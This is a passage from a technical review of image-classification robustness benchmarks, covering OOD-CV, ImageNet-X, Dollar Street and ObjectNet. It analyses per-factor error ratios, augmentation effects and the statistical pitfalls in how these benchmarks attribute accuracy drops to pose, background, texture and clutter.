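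| Pose and texture | 61.9% | 64.8% | 47.1% | 59.8% |
| Pose and context | 60.7% | 67.3% | 43.5% | 57.3% |
| Pose and weather | 49.8% | 57.8% | 51.4% | 63.7% |

In the second version, pose lowers scores the least on its own but has the largest shortfalls when combined with other factors, between 12 and 14 points. A developer who looked only at the single-factor scores would probably put off working on pose.

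Zhao and colleagues describe the factors as amplifying each other in all three tasks. For detection and pose estimation, whether they do depends on how the combined effect is predicted. In the first version, Faster R-CNN scored 26.1 with a new pose and a new context together. Adding the separate drops predicts 25.4, so by that method there was no extra loss. Multiplying the fractions of the score kept under each factor predicts 30.6, which would make this a clear case of amplification. For pose estimation, a new shape and a new texture together gave 33.1%, also slightly above the 32.5% that adding predicts.

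The classification results may also be due to the combined test sets containing different photographs from the single-factor sets. A photograph with two unusual factors may be more unusual in each of them than a photograph with only one. To rule that out, researchers would need photographs of the same car upright in the street, upright in a lobby, on its roof in the street and on its roof in the lobby.

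### The 2022 challenge

The 2022 OOD-CV challenge had separate tracks for classification, detection and pose estimation. It ran in two phases, each with a different test set. The organisers ranked teams by average score on the photographs with a new factor.

Guo and colleagues won the classification track with SwinV2-B, a larger relative of Swin-T. Without any special treatment, it averaged 89.2% over the six factors in the first phase. It scored 95.3% on new textures and 92.1% on new weather, both higher than its 90.9% on the IID test set. Either the new textures posed no difficulty for this network or the photographs were easier in other ways.

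The team then added heavy augmentation. They cut objects out of training images, distorted and recoloured them, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They also pasted unrelated objects on top and simulated rain, snow, fog and sunshine. This raised the average to 91.2%. About two thirds of the gain came from occlusion, which rose from 83.6% to 91.7%. Weather rose by 1.3 points, and pose and texture did not change. The organisers may have made the occluded test images by pasting, as they did for the second version of the dataset. If so, the team had trained on almost exactly the kind of image in the test, and the gain doesn't establish that the network would cope better with a real person standing in front of a car.

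The largest improvement came from training on the test photographs without their labels. The network predicted labels for them, and the team trained it further on these predictions, giving more weight to those that looked reliable and updating them every three epochs. This raised the average to 94.2%, with a gain of 7 points on context. Accuracy on the IID test set fell from 90.8% to 87.1%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the larger number of out-of-distribution photographs in the test data. The final system did better on out-of-distribution photographs than on IID ones, but it had adapted to the out-of-distribution photographs, so they were no longer as new to it as they had been to ResNet-50.

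In the second phase, the average was 87.0%, with 98.0% on occlusion and 77.5% on texture.

*1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Object Detection Track* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023; a different Zhao) describes a similar method. The detector scored 74.4 mAP@50 on the first test set with weak augmentation and 83.2 with strong augmentation. Further training on ImageNet photographs, using boxes the detector generated itself, raised the score to 85.3. Training on the unlabelled test photographs added only 0.6 points in the first phase but 3.1 in the second, where combining several detectors gave a final score of 73.9. The paper reports only averages over the factors, so it isn't possible to tell whether context remained the main problem.

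Both teams used ImageNet-1k as well as the benchmark's own training set. The ban on outside data evidently didn't extend to it.

### Later work on OOD-CV

*A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* (Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2024) also lets models adapt to unlabelled photographs and reports results for each factor. Its method, UGT, describes objects as arrangements of parts. A wheel with an odd texture may look unfamiliar, but it is usually still at the bottom of the car. UGT therefore adjusts its catalogue of parts to the new photographs, keeping it close to the original, and learns where each part belongs from the labelled training photographs.

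UGT raised accuracy over CompNet, the model it extends, from 74.7% to 93.6% on new textures, from 68.3% to 85.6% on new weather and from 79.0% to 87.5% on new contexts. Accuracy on new shapes rose by 15.4 points, more than on new contexts. The idea about parts is therefore probably not the whole explanation, because a new shape changes the arrangement of parts and so should have shown the smallest gain.

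Scores can vary more between methods than between factors. On new textures, the eleven rival adaptation methods that started from pretrained networks scored from 59.4% to 91.8%. Adapting to one kind of novelty also gave models little protection against another. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by pasting objects over the test photographs without letting any model adapt to the change. With 20–40% of the object covered, UGT fell from 85.0% to 62.0% on all factors combined. The rival method MIC fell from 83.7% to 54.0%, and to 26.2% with 60–80% covered.

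*Source-Free and Image-Only Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Category Level Object Pose Estimation* (2024) extends this kind of test to 3D pose. It reports separate results for individual factors and includes further tests that add occlusion or digital noise.

The competitions continued for at least two more years. *The 2nd Workshop and Challenges for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Computer Vision* (2023) included a paper on adapting CLIP to new kinds of images, and the *OOD-CV UNICORN Challenge 2024* (2024) ran from June to August.

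In 2025, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training set and tested it on generated images of the same ten classes with gradually increasing snow, rain or fog. Accuracy stayed at about 95% in light weather and fell only at stronger settings, with fog causing the largest drop. At every setting, accuracy was higher than on OOD-CV's real weather photographs. They suspect that part of the accuracy drop on those photographs comes from other properties of the web images, such as quality, size and noise.

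That is plausible, but the generated images may just be easier, with or without snow. The 95% on mild generated images is about 10 points higher than ResNet-50's score on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs in either version.

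## Labelling the factors in photographs that already exist

OOD-CV required a search for thousands of new photographs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues instead took the 50,000 test photographs in ImageNet's validation set and had people record how each differs from a few easy examples of its class. The result, ImageNet-X, consists only of labels, so anyone who already has a model's answers on those photographs can sort them by factor without running the model again.

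### Three prototypes and sixteen factors

Annotators saw each photograph next to the same three prototypes of its class, because it is hard to say what is unusual about a photograph without something to compare it with. They ticked every factor that made the photograph different from the prototypes, then wrote a short description and a one-word summary. A single trained annotator labelled each photograph, except in a subset that several people reviewed to check quality.

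The prototypes are the three photographs in each class that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. The standard of comparison is therefore what was easiest for one network, which may not be what a person would call typical. The prototypes were also easy for 115 models more accurate than ResNet-50, which classified 99.4% of them correctly on average.

Factor labels mean different things in ImageNet-X and OOD-CV. In OOD-CV, a photograph labelled as having a new pose shows one that is missing from the training set. The pose label in ImageNet-X means that the pose differs from those in three other photographs, and the training set may contain hundreds like it. The ImageNet validation set is meant to be an IID test set for classifiers trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet-X sorts a model's errors on fairly ordinary photographs.

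| Factor | What it covers | Photographs ticked | Top factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Different pose, or a different position in the frame | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | Different surroundings | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Pattern | For example, stripes | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Colour | Different colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Subcategory | A distinct type or breed, such as a minivan among cars | 3,606 | 586 |
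| Smaller | Object fills little of the frame | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| Shape | Different shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| Multiple objects | Another prominent object in view | 1,837 | 41 |
| Partial view | Edge of the frame cuts the object off | 1,504 | 640 |
| Texture | Different surface, such as a shorn sheep | 878 | 283 |
| Style | For example, a sketch | 574 | 44 |
| Darker | Darker lighting | 515 | 123 |
| Larger | Object dominates the frame | 390 | 151 |
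| Object blocking | Another object hides part of it | 219 | 80 |
| Person blocking | A person or hand hides part of it | 105 | 60 |
| Brighter | Brighter lighting | 95 | 45 |

Annotators ticked 2.4 factors per photograph on average. They ticked pose for 80% of the photographs and background for 71%, because few photographs match all three prototypes in either respect. To find each photograph's main difference from the prototypes, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose one top factor. They used a language model to turn the annotator's description and each ticked factor into lists of numbers, and kept the factor whose list was closest to the description's. In one example, an annotator ticked six factors for a photograph of a cow and wrote "cow in water at the beach", which would presumably make background the top factor.

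The method depends on how annotators word their descriptions. They ticked "multiple objects" 1,837 times, but it became the top factor only 41 times, perhaps because someone who notices a ball next to a dog writes "ball" rather than "multiple objects". The counts of top factors add up to only 46,027, so about 4,000 photographs seem to have none. A top factor is only the difference that stood out most, so a photograph filed under texture may also have an odd background.

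Comparing the labels for 12,000 training photographs with those for the validation photographs gives a rough check on consistency. Annotators ticked pattern for 57% of the training photographs but only 31% of the validation photographs, although Youbi Idrissi and colleagues describe the factors in the two sets as similarly distributed. The gap is too large to be chance, so either the two sets differ more than an IID split should, or the annotators became more willing to tick the box.

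### What an error ratio of 2 means

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' main example is a vision transformer that misclassifies 16% of the photographs. Its error ratio for texture is about 2.1, so it misclassifies about 34% (2.1 × 16%) of the photographs whose top factor is texture.

That is a high error rate, but it applies to only 283 photographs, so it accounts for few of the transformer's errors. The transformer gets about 96 of them wrong, compared with the 45 expected at its average error rate. Lowering the texture error rate to the average would correct about 50 predictions and raise overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Pose has a low ratio, between about 0.7 and 0.8 in some ResNet-50s that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained, but it is the top factor for 15,031 photographs. At a ratio of 0.75, the transformer would get about 1,800 of those wrong, nearly twenty times as many as for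 texture.

Some ratios also rest on very few photographs. The transformer's ratio for object blocking is slightly above 2, which corresponds to an error rate of about 33% on 80 photographs. The standard error of that rate is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 80), or about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 43%. The corresponding interval for the ratio is 1.4 to 2.7. Blocked objects are probably harder than average for this model, but the ratios for blocking, texture and subcategory are too close to rank, since all three lie between 2.02 and 2.11.

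Style has only 44 photographs, so each additional error raises the ratio by 0.14. A model whose true error rate is the same on sketches and similar images as on everything else could easily get a ratio of 0.4 or 1.6 by chance.

The groups of photographs get even smaller when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues split the factors by type of object. For birds, DINO, a transformer that learned from unlabelled images, has a ratio of 12.9 for both object blocking and shape. Identical values this high suggest that both are at the upper limit, which would mean that DINO got every such photograph wrong. Each value probably comes from one or a few photographs of birds.

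Testing more models doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every model runs on the same 80 photographs. If those happen to be difficult for another reason, such as poor focus, all the models will seem to have trouble with blocked objects.

### The same weak spots in 2,200 models

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared more than 2,200 models in four groups: those trained on ImageNet-1k's labels, those trained on more data, those trained on images without labels (self-supervised models) and those trained with methods meant to make them robust. The ratios were similar across the groups. They were highest for texture, subcategory and occlusion, and lowest for pose, pattern and brighter lighting. The low ratio for pose seems to conflict with OOD-CV's results.

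Pose probably appears mild partly because of how the photographs were labelled. Most photographs differ from the prototypes in pose, so those with pose as their top factor tend to be the ones where the annotator saw nothing more unusual. Many of the most common one-word summaries, such as "side-view" and "facing-left", describe poses that are not a severe test.

The models differed somewhat. ResNet-50 had a ratio of about 2.5 for texture, against 2.1 for the transformer. ResNet-50 also had a ratio of 2.0 for multiple objects, against 1.2 for SimCLR, a self-supervised network of the same type, but only 41 photographs have multiple objects as their top factor. Weaknesses varied more by type of object than by model. The transformer's errors on snakes were associated with occlusion, and its errors on dogs with the breed and other objects in the photograph.

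As a check, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated the analysis using every ticked factor instead of only the top one. Their main conclusions held, with subcategory and texture still the two worst factors. The rarer factors changed rank, and style moved from tenth mildest to fourth while brighter lighting moved from third to tenth.

### Does a breakdown add anything to overall accuracy?

Among the 209 models tested in the paper, most of them convolutional networks, overall accuracy was a good predictor of accuracy on each factor, including texture and shape. A developer choosing among them could therefore have relied on overall accuracy without the factor labels, which weakens the case for labelling. Two models could in principle have the same average and opposite weaknesses, but there were no striking examples among the 209. Training on more data raised accuracy on all the factors, while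 methods designed for robustness made no significant difference.

For the common factors, this follows almost entirely from how overall accuracy is calculated. Pose, background, colour and pattern are the top factors for 91% of the photographs that have one, so overall accuracy is largely an average of accuracy on those four. Texture is the top factor for only 0.6% of the photographs. A model could do badly on all 283 of them and barely lower its average, so the regularity for texture is a real finding about the models.

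Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reply that to separate robustness from general performance, researchers should compare how models' errors are distributed, which the error ratio measures, rather than their accuracy. A model that gets 100% overall must get 100% on every factor, so accuracy on each factor has to rise as models improve.

The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but the breakdown still doesn't tell these models apart, because their error ratios were similar too. The labels do describe weaknesses that the models share. The 209 models were already alike in that all of them had trained on ImageNet or been adapted to it. Foundation models with other training data could show a different pattern.

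The error ratio can also make a better model look less robust. In EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, the error ratios grew with model size. Larger versions are normally more accurate, so their errors probably fell by a larger proportion on easy photographs than on hard ones.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also checked whether the ratios relate to performance on other test sets. Across models, texture correlated most strongly with results on both ImageNet-A (0.96) and ObjectNet (0.98). This is probably because models with low texture ratios are better in general. If the correlations showed what makes a test set hard, pose or background should have come first for ObjectNet, whose photographers deliberately varied rotation, background and viewpoint.

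ImageNet's labels are least reliable for the same factors on which the models are weak. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the original labels with a later relabelling and found that the original labels were about as accurate as the best models on each factor. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 12% of the validation labels are wrong, and found that a third of the photographs show objects from more than one class. A model can therefore be marked wrong for naming the right breed of dog, or for naming the desk in a photograph labelled "computer mouse". Such cases may partly explain the high ratios for subcategory and multiple objects.

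### Side effects of augmentation

Researchers can also use ImageNet-X to look for side effects of training methods. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 many times, changing only the strength of one augmentation and the random seed.

Random cropping, which trains the network on pieces of each photograph, lowered the ratios for pose, partial view and pattern but raised the ratio for subcategory. Random colour changes lowered the ratios for colour and darker lighting but raised the one for pose. Blurring helped with texture and subcategory but again worsened pose. It presumably helped with texture because it removes fine detail and forces the network to use other cues. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that every augmentation has unexpected drawbacks.

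Some of these harms may not be real. Because each photograph has one top factor, the ratios always average 1, so when one falls another must rise. Suppose a network errs on 25% of all photographs and 20% of the pose photographs, for a pose ratio of 0.80. If colour changes help it with some other photographs and its overall error rate falls to 24%, the pose ratio rises to 0.83, even though the network still gets the same pose photographs wrong. In the experiment, the pose ratio stayed between about 0.78 and 0.82. To find out whether colour changes harm recognition of unusual poses, researchers would need the network's accuracy on the pose photographs.

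### Household photographs from richer and poorer homes

The same labels can help explain why models do worse for some groups of people. Dollar Street contains about 38,000 photographs of household objects from 54 countries, along with each household's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) found that recognition systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes, even within India.

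*Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) looked for reasons by applying the ImageNet-X procedure to about 14,000 of the photographs. Annotators from Indonesia compared each one with three prototypes, again chosen by a ResNet-50. The main model, a version of CLIP, had the right class among its first five guesses for 92.6% of photographs from high-income homes, 83.4% from middle-income homes and 66.9% from low-income homes. Image resolution explained little of the errors, as did the number of training photographs per class for the other models tested.

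Most factors were about equally common at all income levels. The exception was texture, which annotators ticked for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

Gustafson and colleagues subtract 1 from the error ratio, so the +0.88 they report for texture corresponds to 1.88 on ImageNet-X's scale. On that scale, object blocking had a ratio of 1.76 and smaller objects 1.73. For low-income homes, the ratios were 2.7 for texture, 2.2 for occlusion and 1.9 for darker lighting. For high-income homes, small objects had the highest ratio, at 3.8. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that texture, occlusion and darkness are the factors most associated with the income gap, but acknowledge that such associations are not causal.

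The ratios for subgroups are easy to misread. The texture ratio for sofas in Africa is 8.2. If the baseline were African sofas alone, the ratio's upper limit would allow that value only if CLIP got at most about one in eight of them wrong, but they are among its worst results. The baseline must therefore be how common texture is in some larger set of photographs.

The ratios for income groups seem to work the same way. Judging by the number of photographs from each income group, annotators ticked texture for roughly 5% of the whole dataset and 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes. If the low-income ratio of 2.7 is relative to the whole dataset, texture appears in about 13% of CLIP's errors on low-income homes, which is only about 1.3 times its rate in all photographs from those homes. This reading also reproduces the overall ratio of 1.88 almost exactly, whereas comparing each income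 group with itself would give about 2.7. So unusual textures are much more common in poorer homes, but CLIP may be only slightly worse on them than on other things in the same homes.

The class names are also open to dispute. The households labelled the photographs, and the annotators disputed 18% of those labels. Gustafson and colleagues asked people in several countries about the disputed photographs. The respondents rejected the label about half the time, and those from the region where the photograph was taken rejected it about as often as outsiders. Suggested alternatives included "stick" for a toothbrush and "clay pots" for a refrigerator. A nuisance factor is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. If a household cleans its teeth with a stick, "toothbrush" describes what the object is for, and a model that answers "stick" has not clearly been misled by texture.

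The best evidence that texture matters comes from Gustafson and colleagues, who compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 33.0% on all photographs, and from 25.2% to 29.3% on low-income photographs labelled with texture. We would expect this larger gain if texture causes some of the errors, but there are at most about 400 photographs in that group, so the gain amounts to about 16 photographs or fewer.

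### Having models assign the labels

Labelling photographs by hand is slow, and annotators can only mark factors that someone has already listed. Vision-language models, which take an image and answer questions about it in text, can both suggest factors and label the photographs.

In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) used a GPT model to propose the factors. They showed it pairs of photographs from a dataset and asked how they differed and which properties could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The proposals covered the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including noise and lighting. The model then listed possible values for each property, such as "standing" and "lying down" for pose, and assigned one to every photograph. A search program looked for combinations of values on which the tested classifier did worse than on the broader groups containing them, and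 found about 500 for CLIP.

A combination such as "lying down, indoors, dim light" is more specific than a single top factor, but it covers fewer photographs. Chen and colleagues discard groups of fewer than ten, but even with groups of ten, chance produces many apparent weaknesses. A classifier that is right 80% of the time on every kind of photograph will get at least half of a random group of ten wrong about 3% of the time. Among 1,000 such groups, about 33 would show a weakness that doesn't exist. A developer would want to confirm each apparent weakness on new photographs before acting on it.

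*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) looks for the weaknesses of medical image classifiers using the reports and records that accompany the scans. It compares the error rate on images that have an attribute with the rate on images that lack it, whereas the error ratio uses the rate on all images, including those with the attribute, as its baseline. The two methods give nearly the same result for a rare factor. But ImageNet-X's annotators ticked pose for 80% of the photographs, so the error ratio for pose can't go above 1.25 even if every error falls on those photographs.

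The labels may be wrong, and small errors can matter. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, had a vision-language model repeat labelling that people had already done. In four of five experiments, the model agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. With the model's labels, all the comparisons kept their direction, but one difference shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5 and was no longer statistically significant. Differences between factors are often of that size.

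Errors in the labels would distort the results more if the labelling model and the tested model tended to fail on the same photographs. If both miss a cat that is mostly behind a curtain, the tested model's mistake is counted in the group without occlusion, and occlusion looks less harmful than it is.

Human checking can catch some of this. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel ImageNet's validation set, and added labels for a few other properties, such as whether an object is a toy or drawing, or appears only as a reflection. An earlier case study looked at difficult photographs where the annotators and GPT-4o disagreed. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half the cases, and kept their original answer in the rest. Volkov and colleagues concluded that people and models label better together than either does alone. Their annotators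 are now reviewing the photographs a second time, with a multimodal model's answers as suggestions.

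## Photographs taken to instruction

For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in unusual positions and places, such as a frying pan lying face down on a bed. Such pictures are rare among the photographs people choose to take and post, which were all that ImageNet-X's annotators could label. ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs, each labelled with the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint.

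### What the workers did

Barbu and colleagues started from a list of 420 household objects. They dropped those that workers could not easily move (beds), handle safely (fire alarms) or agree on (armbands), and 52 that were too rare, such as golf clubs. That left 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw ten class names on their phones and picked one they had at home, or asked for ten more. To keep mugs and chairs from dominating the dataset, the system more often offered classes that had few photographs. It then showed an animated box turning from the object's usual position to the required one, with faces labelled as, for example, the front and top of a chair. The worker carried the object to the assigned room, posed it and lined it up with the box on the camera screen. Barbu and colleagues showed no example photographs, since these might have steered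 workers towards one kind of chair.

The instructions covered four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom), three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees and from the side) and 50 rotations spread over a sphere. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees.

Workers submitted 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues rejected 48% of them. In 23% of all submissions, workers who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. A further problem was that 20% came from places where many workers shared the same rooms, and 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. Some photographs had more than one of these problems.

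The labels record the instructions, which photographers did not always follow. Checkers removed only photographs that clearly violated them, and Barbu and colleagues warn that the true rotations are less evenly spread than the requested ones because some objects are hard to turn.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the photographs to adjust any model. Each photograph has a red border one pixel wide, which users must remove before testing. The border makes it easier to recognize ObjectNet photographs that have leaked into a training set.

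### Three factors randomised together

In web photographs, plates tend to appear in kitchens, just as cows tend to appear on grass. ObjectNet breaks such links by assigning rooms, rotations and viewpoints at random, so a bedroom is no more likely to contain a pillow than a plate. It therefore comes closer than web photographs to the strict definition of a nuisance as independent of the class.

Randomisation changes several factors at once. Two ObjectNet photographs of teapots will usually differ in room, rotation and viewpoint, and also in the teapot, the lighting and the phone, so a single pair can't show which difference made a classifier fail. Averages over many photographs can better isolate the effect of one factor, such as the room. If workers followed the instructions, the bedroom photographs as a group have about the same mix of rotations and viewpoints as the kitchen photographs.

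The rejections and the awkward objects weaken this balance somewhat. Some positions also introduce new differences. A shovel won't stand on its handle unless somebody holds it, so an unusual rotation often comes with a hand in the picture. A conference reviewer of Barbu and colleagues' paper raised this problem and pointed out that the design doesn't control occlusion or clutter. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that workers hold some classes more than others, that some classes tend to have particular colours, and that nothing guarantees a full range of shapes or textures.

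Rotation and viewpoint also overlap. An upright mug photographed from above and a mug tipped towards a camera at its side can both show the open top. OOD-CV would count both the change in rotation and the change in viewpoint as pose.

### The fall from ImageNet

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L, all trained on ImageNet. On the 113 classes that the two datasets share, the classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The drop was about as large when an answer counted as correct if any of the classifier's top five classes was right. Newer classifiers did better on both datasets, but the gap in accuracy stayed roughly the same.

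This fall can't be attributed to any one factor, because the two datasets differ in many ways. Some ObjectNet photographs are also in-distribution. ObjectNet assigns one of four rooms at random, so about a quarter of its frying pans are in kitchens.

Accuracy varied widely by class. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, correctly classified 60–80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates.

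### The gaps by room, rotation and viewpoint

To explain the fall, Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's results by condition. They report that the best and worst conditions differed by 15 percentage points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint, and conclude that all three factors have a significant effect.

They calculated the gaps in an unusual way, ranking the rooms by classifier accuracy within each class before averaging over classes. The "best room" in the average is therefore the kitchen for some classes and the bedroom for others. A kitchen might help a classifier recognize a frying pan but make it worse at recognizing a pillow, and a plain average for kitchens would hide both effects.

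But ranking the rooms produces a gap even when the room makes no difference. Each class still has a room that comes first by chance, and the ranking puts all of those rooms in the same column, so averaging over the 113 classes can't cancel out the chance differences as it normally would.

Barbu and colleagues don't estimate this chance gap, but published numbers allow a rough estimate. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, counted 18,574 photographs in the 113 shared classes, an average of 164 per class, or about 41 per class and room. ResNet-152's accuracy on those classes was 29%. If it was equally accurate in every room, an accuracy measured on 41 photographs would have a standard error of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 41), or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of four such measurements would exceed the lowest by an average of 2.06 standard errors, or 14.6 points.

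The true chance gap is probably a little smaller, perhaps 13 points on average, because accuracy varies between classes and chance produces smaller gaps when accuracy is near zero. At 5% accuracy, for example, the expected gap is only about 7 points.

The same calculation for three viewpoints, with about 55 photographs each, gives a chance gap of 9 to 10 points.

| Factor | Conditions | Photographs per class and condition | Reported gap | Gap expected from chance alone |
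|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 | 41 | 15 | 13–15 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 15 | 9–10 |
| Rotation | 50 | 3 | 20 | Depends on the grouping |

The reported gap for background is about what ResNet-152 would have produced if the room had no effect. Viewpoint probably has a real effect, because its gap of 15 points is well above the 10 expected by chance. With 113 classes in the average, the chance gap should rarely differ from its expected value by more than a point.

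The square of the observed gap is roughly the sum of the squares of the real gap and the gap due to chance, so the real gap for viewpoint is around √(15² − 10²), or 11 points. For background, the real gap could be from zero to about 7 points.

Rotation is harder to judge. With 50 rotations and only three photographs per class at each, chance alone would separate the best and worst rotations by well over 50 points. The reported 20 points must therefore come from broader groups of rotations, or from something other than a simple comparison of best and worst. Five or six equal groups would produce a gap of about 20 points by chance, but the paper's text doesn't give the grouping. Barbu and colleagues caution that the rotation results are uneven, because some rotations are missing for some classes and the lowest-ranked groups contain few photographs.

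Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level when they keep only the better-performing conditions. One reviewer took this as evidence that some other variable, such as lighting, was not the main cause of the drop. The argument is partly circular, because Barbu and colleagues used the results to choose which conditions to keep. Choosing each class's best room and best viewpoint after the test would raise accuracy by 11 or 12 points even if neither mattered, and choosing among rotations would raise it further. It would be more convincing to pick ordinary conditions in advance, such as an upright chair in a living room, and compare accuracy on those photographs with accuracy on ImageNet.

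The labels are public, so anyone could also measure directly how often chance alone produces a gap of at least 15 points, by shuffling the room labels within each class and repeating the ranking many times.

None of this affects the overall fall of 40 to 45 points, which is calculated without any ranking. Its standard error from the choice of photographs is well under one point. The ranking does leave it uncertain how much of the fall is due to each factor. If the real gaps are about 7 points for background and 11 for viewpoint, moving every object from an average room and viewpoint to its best ones would recover less than 10 points. All four rooms may be harder than ImageNet's typical backgrounds, but comparing the rooms with each other can't show that.

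### Clutter and framing

Borji argued that part of the fall in accuracy on ObjectNet came from photographs containing several objects, not from the randomised factors. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, often in close-up. An ObjectNet photograph of a banana may also show a toaster, a kettle and part of a sink, and a prediction of "toaster" is counted as wrong.

Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs and gave the classifiers only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the same classifiers, which recovers roughly a quarter to a third of the fall in accuracy. When Borji ran both the whole photographs and the crops through his own code, cropping improved accuracy more, by 20 to 30 points. His accuracies on whole photographs were lower than the original ones, possibly because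 he didn't average predictions over altered copies of each image. For bananas, cropping raised accuracy from 27% to 70%.

Borji calculated that even if cropping added 30 points to the best original ObjectNet results, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

The points recovered by cropping may not be due to reduced clutter alone, because cropping removes the other objects but also removes most of the room, which Barbu and colleagues randomised, and makes the object larger. Borji acknowledged in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), an earlier version of the analysis, that he had not measured how much more cluttered ObjectNet is than ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which tested a family of large pretrained classifiers, also describes ObjectNet photographs as usually containing several objects. Its models' improvements followed the same trend on whole photographs and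 on Borji's crops, so clutter doesn't seem to have changed which training helped.

The object's size and position in the frame matter too. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) enlarged each photograph by different amounts and cropped squares at nine positions. For each position, they counted the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly at one or more zoom levels. The centre beat the worst position by about 23 points on ObjectNet, and by 1 to 5 points on most of the other test sets.

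ObjectNet's photographs were taken with phones and are long and narrow, with sides in a ratio of 2:3 or 9:16. A standard classifier takes a square from the middle, which discards more than half of a 9:16 photograph. The object is normally inside the square, but it may be small. Zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained classifier that Taesiri and colleagues tested. It didn't help CLIP, which seems to need some background around an object. The researchers worry that a model could improve on ObjectNet by learning to zoom to the centre rather than by learning to recognize objects in odd poses.

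Taesiri and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ObjectNet using 36 crops of each photograph at different zooms and positions. Accuracy rose from 36% with the standard crop to 70% with the best of the 36. The 70% is an upper limit, because a photograph counted as correct if any crop gave the right answer. Guessing 36 different classes at random would be correct 32% of the time under the same rule.

Object detectors are supposed to find objects in crowded scenes, so they offer another check on whether clutter explains ObjectNet's difficulty. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, ran two detectors trained on MS-COCO on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes. Average precision fell from 51.2 on MS-COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet for one detector, and from 49.1 to 20.3 for the other. Clutter alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difficulty. The size of the fall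 is less reliable because each photograph has a box around only one object, so a detector could lose precision for correctly finding a second object from one of the 29 classes.

In preliminary experiments reported in *Growing ObjectNet* (2022), Mayo, Lu and colleagues from the original team found that models adapt fairly easily to artificial occlusion but not to real occlusion, perhaps because the outline of a pasted object is easy to detect. The occlusion scores in OOD-CV-v2 call for caution because they also come from pasted objects. The team planned a new version of ObjectNet that would control how much of an object is hidden and whether its most recognizable parts are visible.

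### Does retraining help?

A classifier might do badly on ObjectNet only because phone photographs of people's homes look different from ImageNet photographs. If so, training on a few ObjectNet examples should help a lot. To test this, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their own licence and retrained ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs. They changed only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class names.

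| Training photographs per class | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

The paper reports that eight photographs per class raised accuracy by 10 points here, compared with an average of about 37 points on eleven other datasets. It attributes the difficulty to the randomised factors rather than to the particular look of the photographs.

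The comparison with 37 points is not quite fair, because much of the early gain on a new dataset comes from learning class names the network has never used, and ResNet-152 had already been trained on the 113 shared classes. The test with all 313 classes is closer to the usual situation. A new last layer would start near zero accuracy on those, so the gain from eight photographs is about 23 points. That is still less than on most of the other datasets, although ObjectNet has many classes to tell apart.

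Half of the answers were still wrong after retraining with 64 examples per class, so the problem is more than mismatched class names or quirks of phone cameras. But the retraining can't show how much of the error comes from rotation and how much from clutter, because the training photographs had both. A last layer can only recombine features that the network already computes, and if those features mix a banana with the toaster beside it, more examples won't separate them. Retraining the whole network might have given a different result.

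### How well people do

Some ObjectNet photographs are hard even for people to identify. While drawing bounding boxes, Borji found a printer in dim light, a container of pet food that he could identify only from its label, and a few photographs with the wrong class name. If many photographs were like these, part of the fall in accuracy would be due to unclear or mislabelled photographs rather than weak classifiers.

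In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, seven people named the objects in ObjectNet scenes with about 95% accuracy. Borji objected that the classifiers faced a different task. Someone who lists everything on a kitchen counter will usually include the labelled object, while a classifier gets one guess, or at most five.

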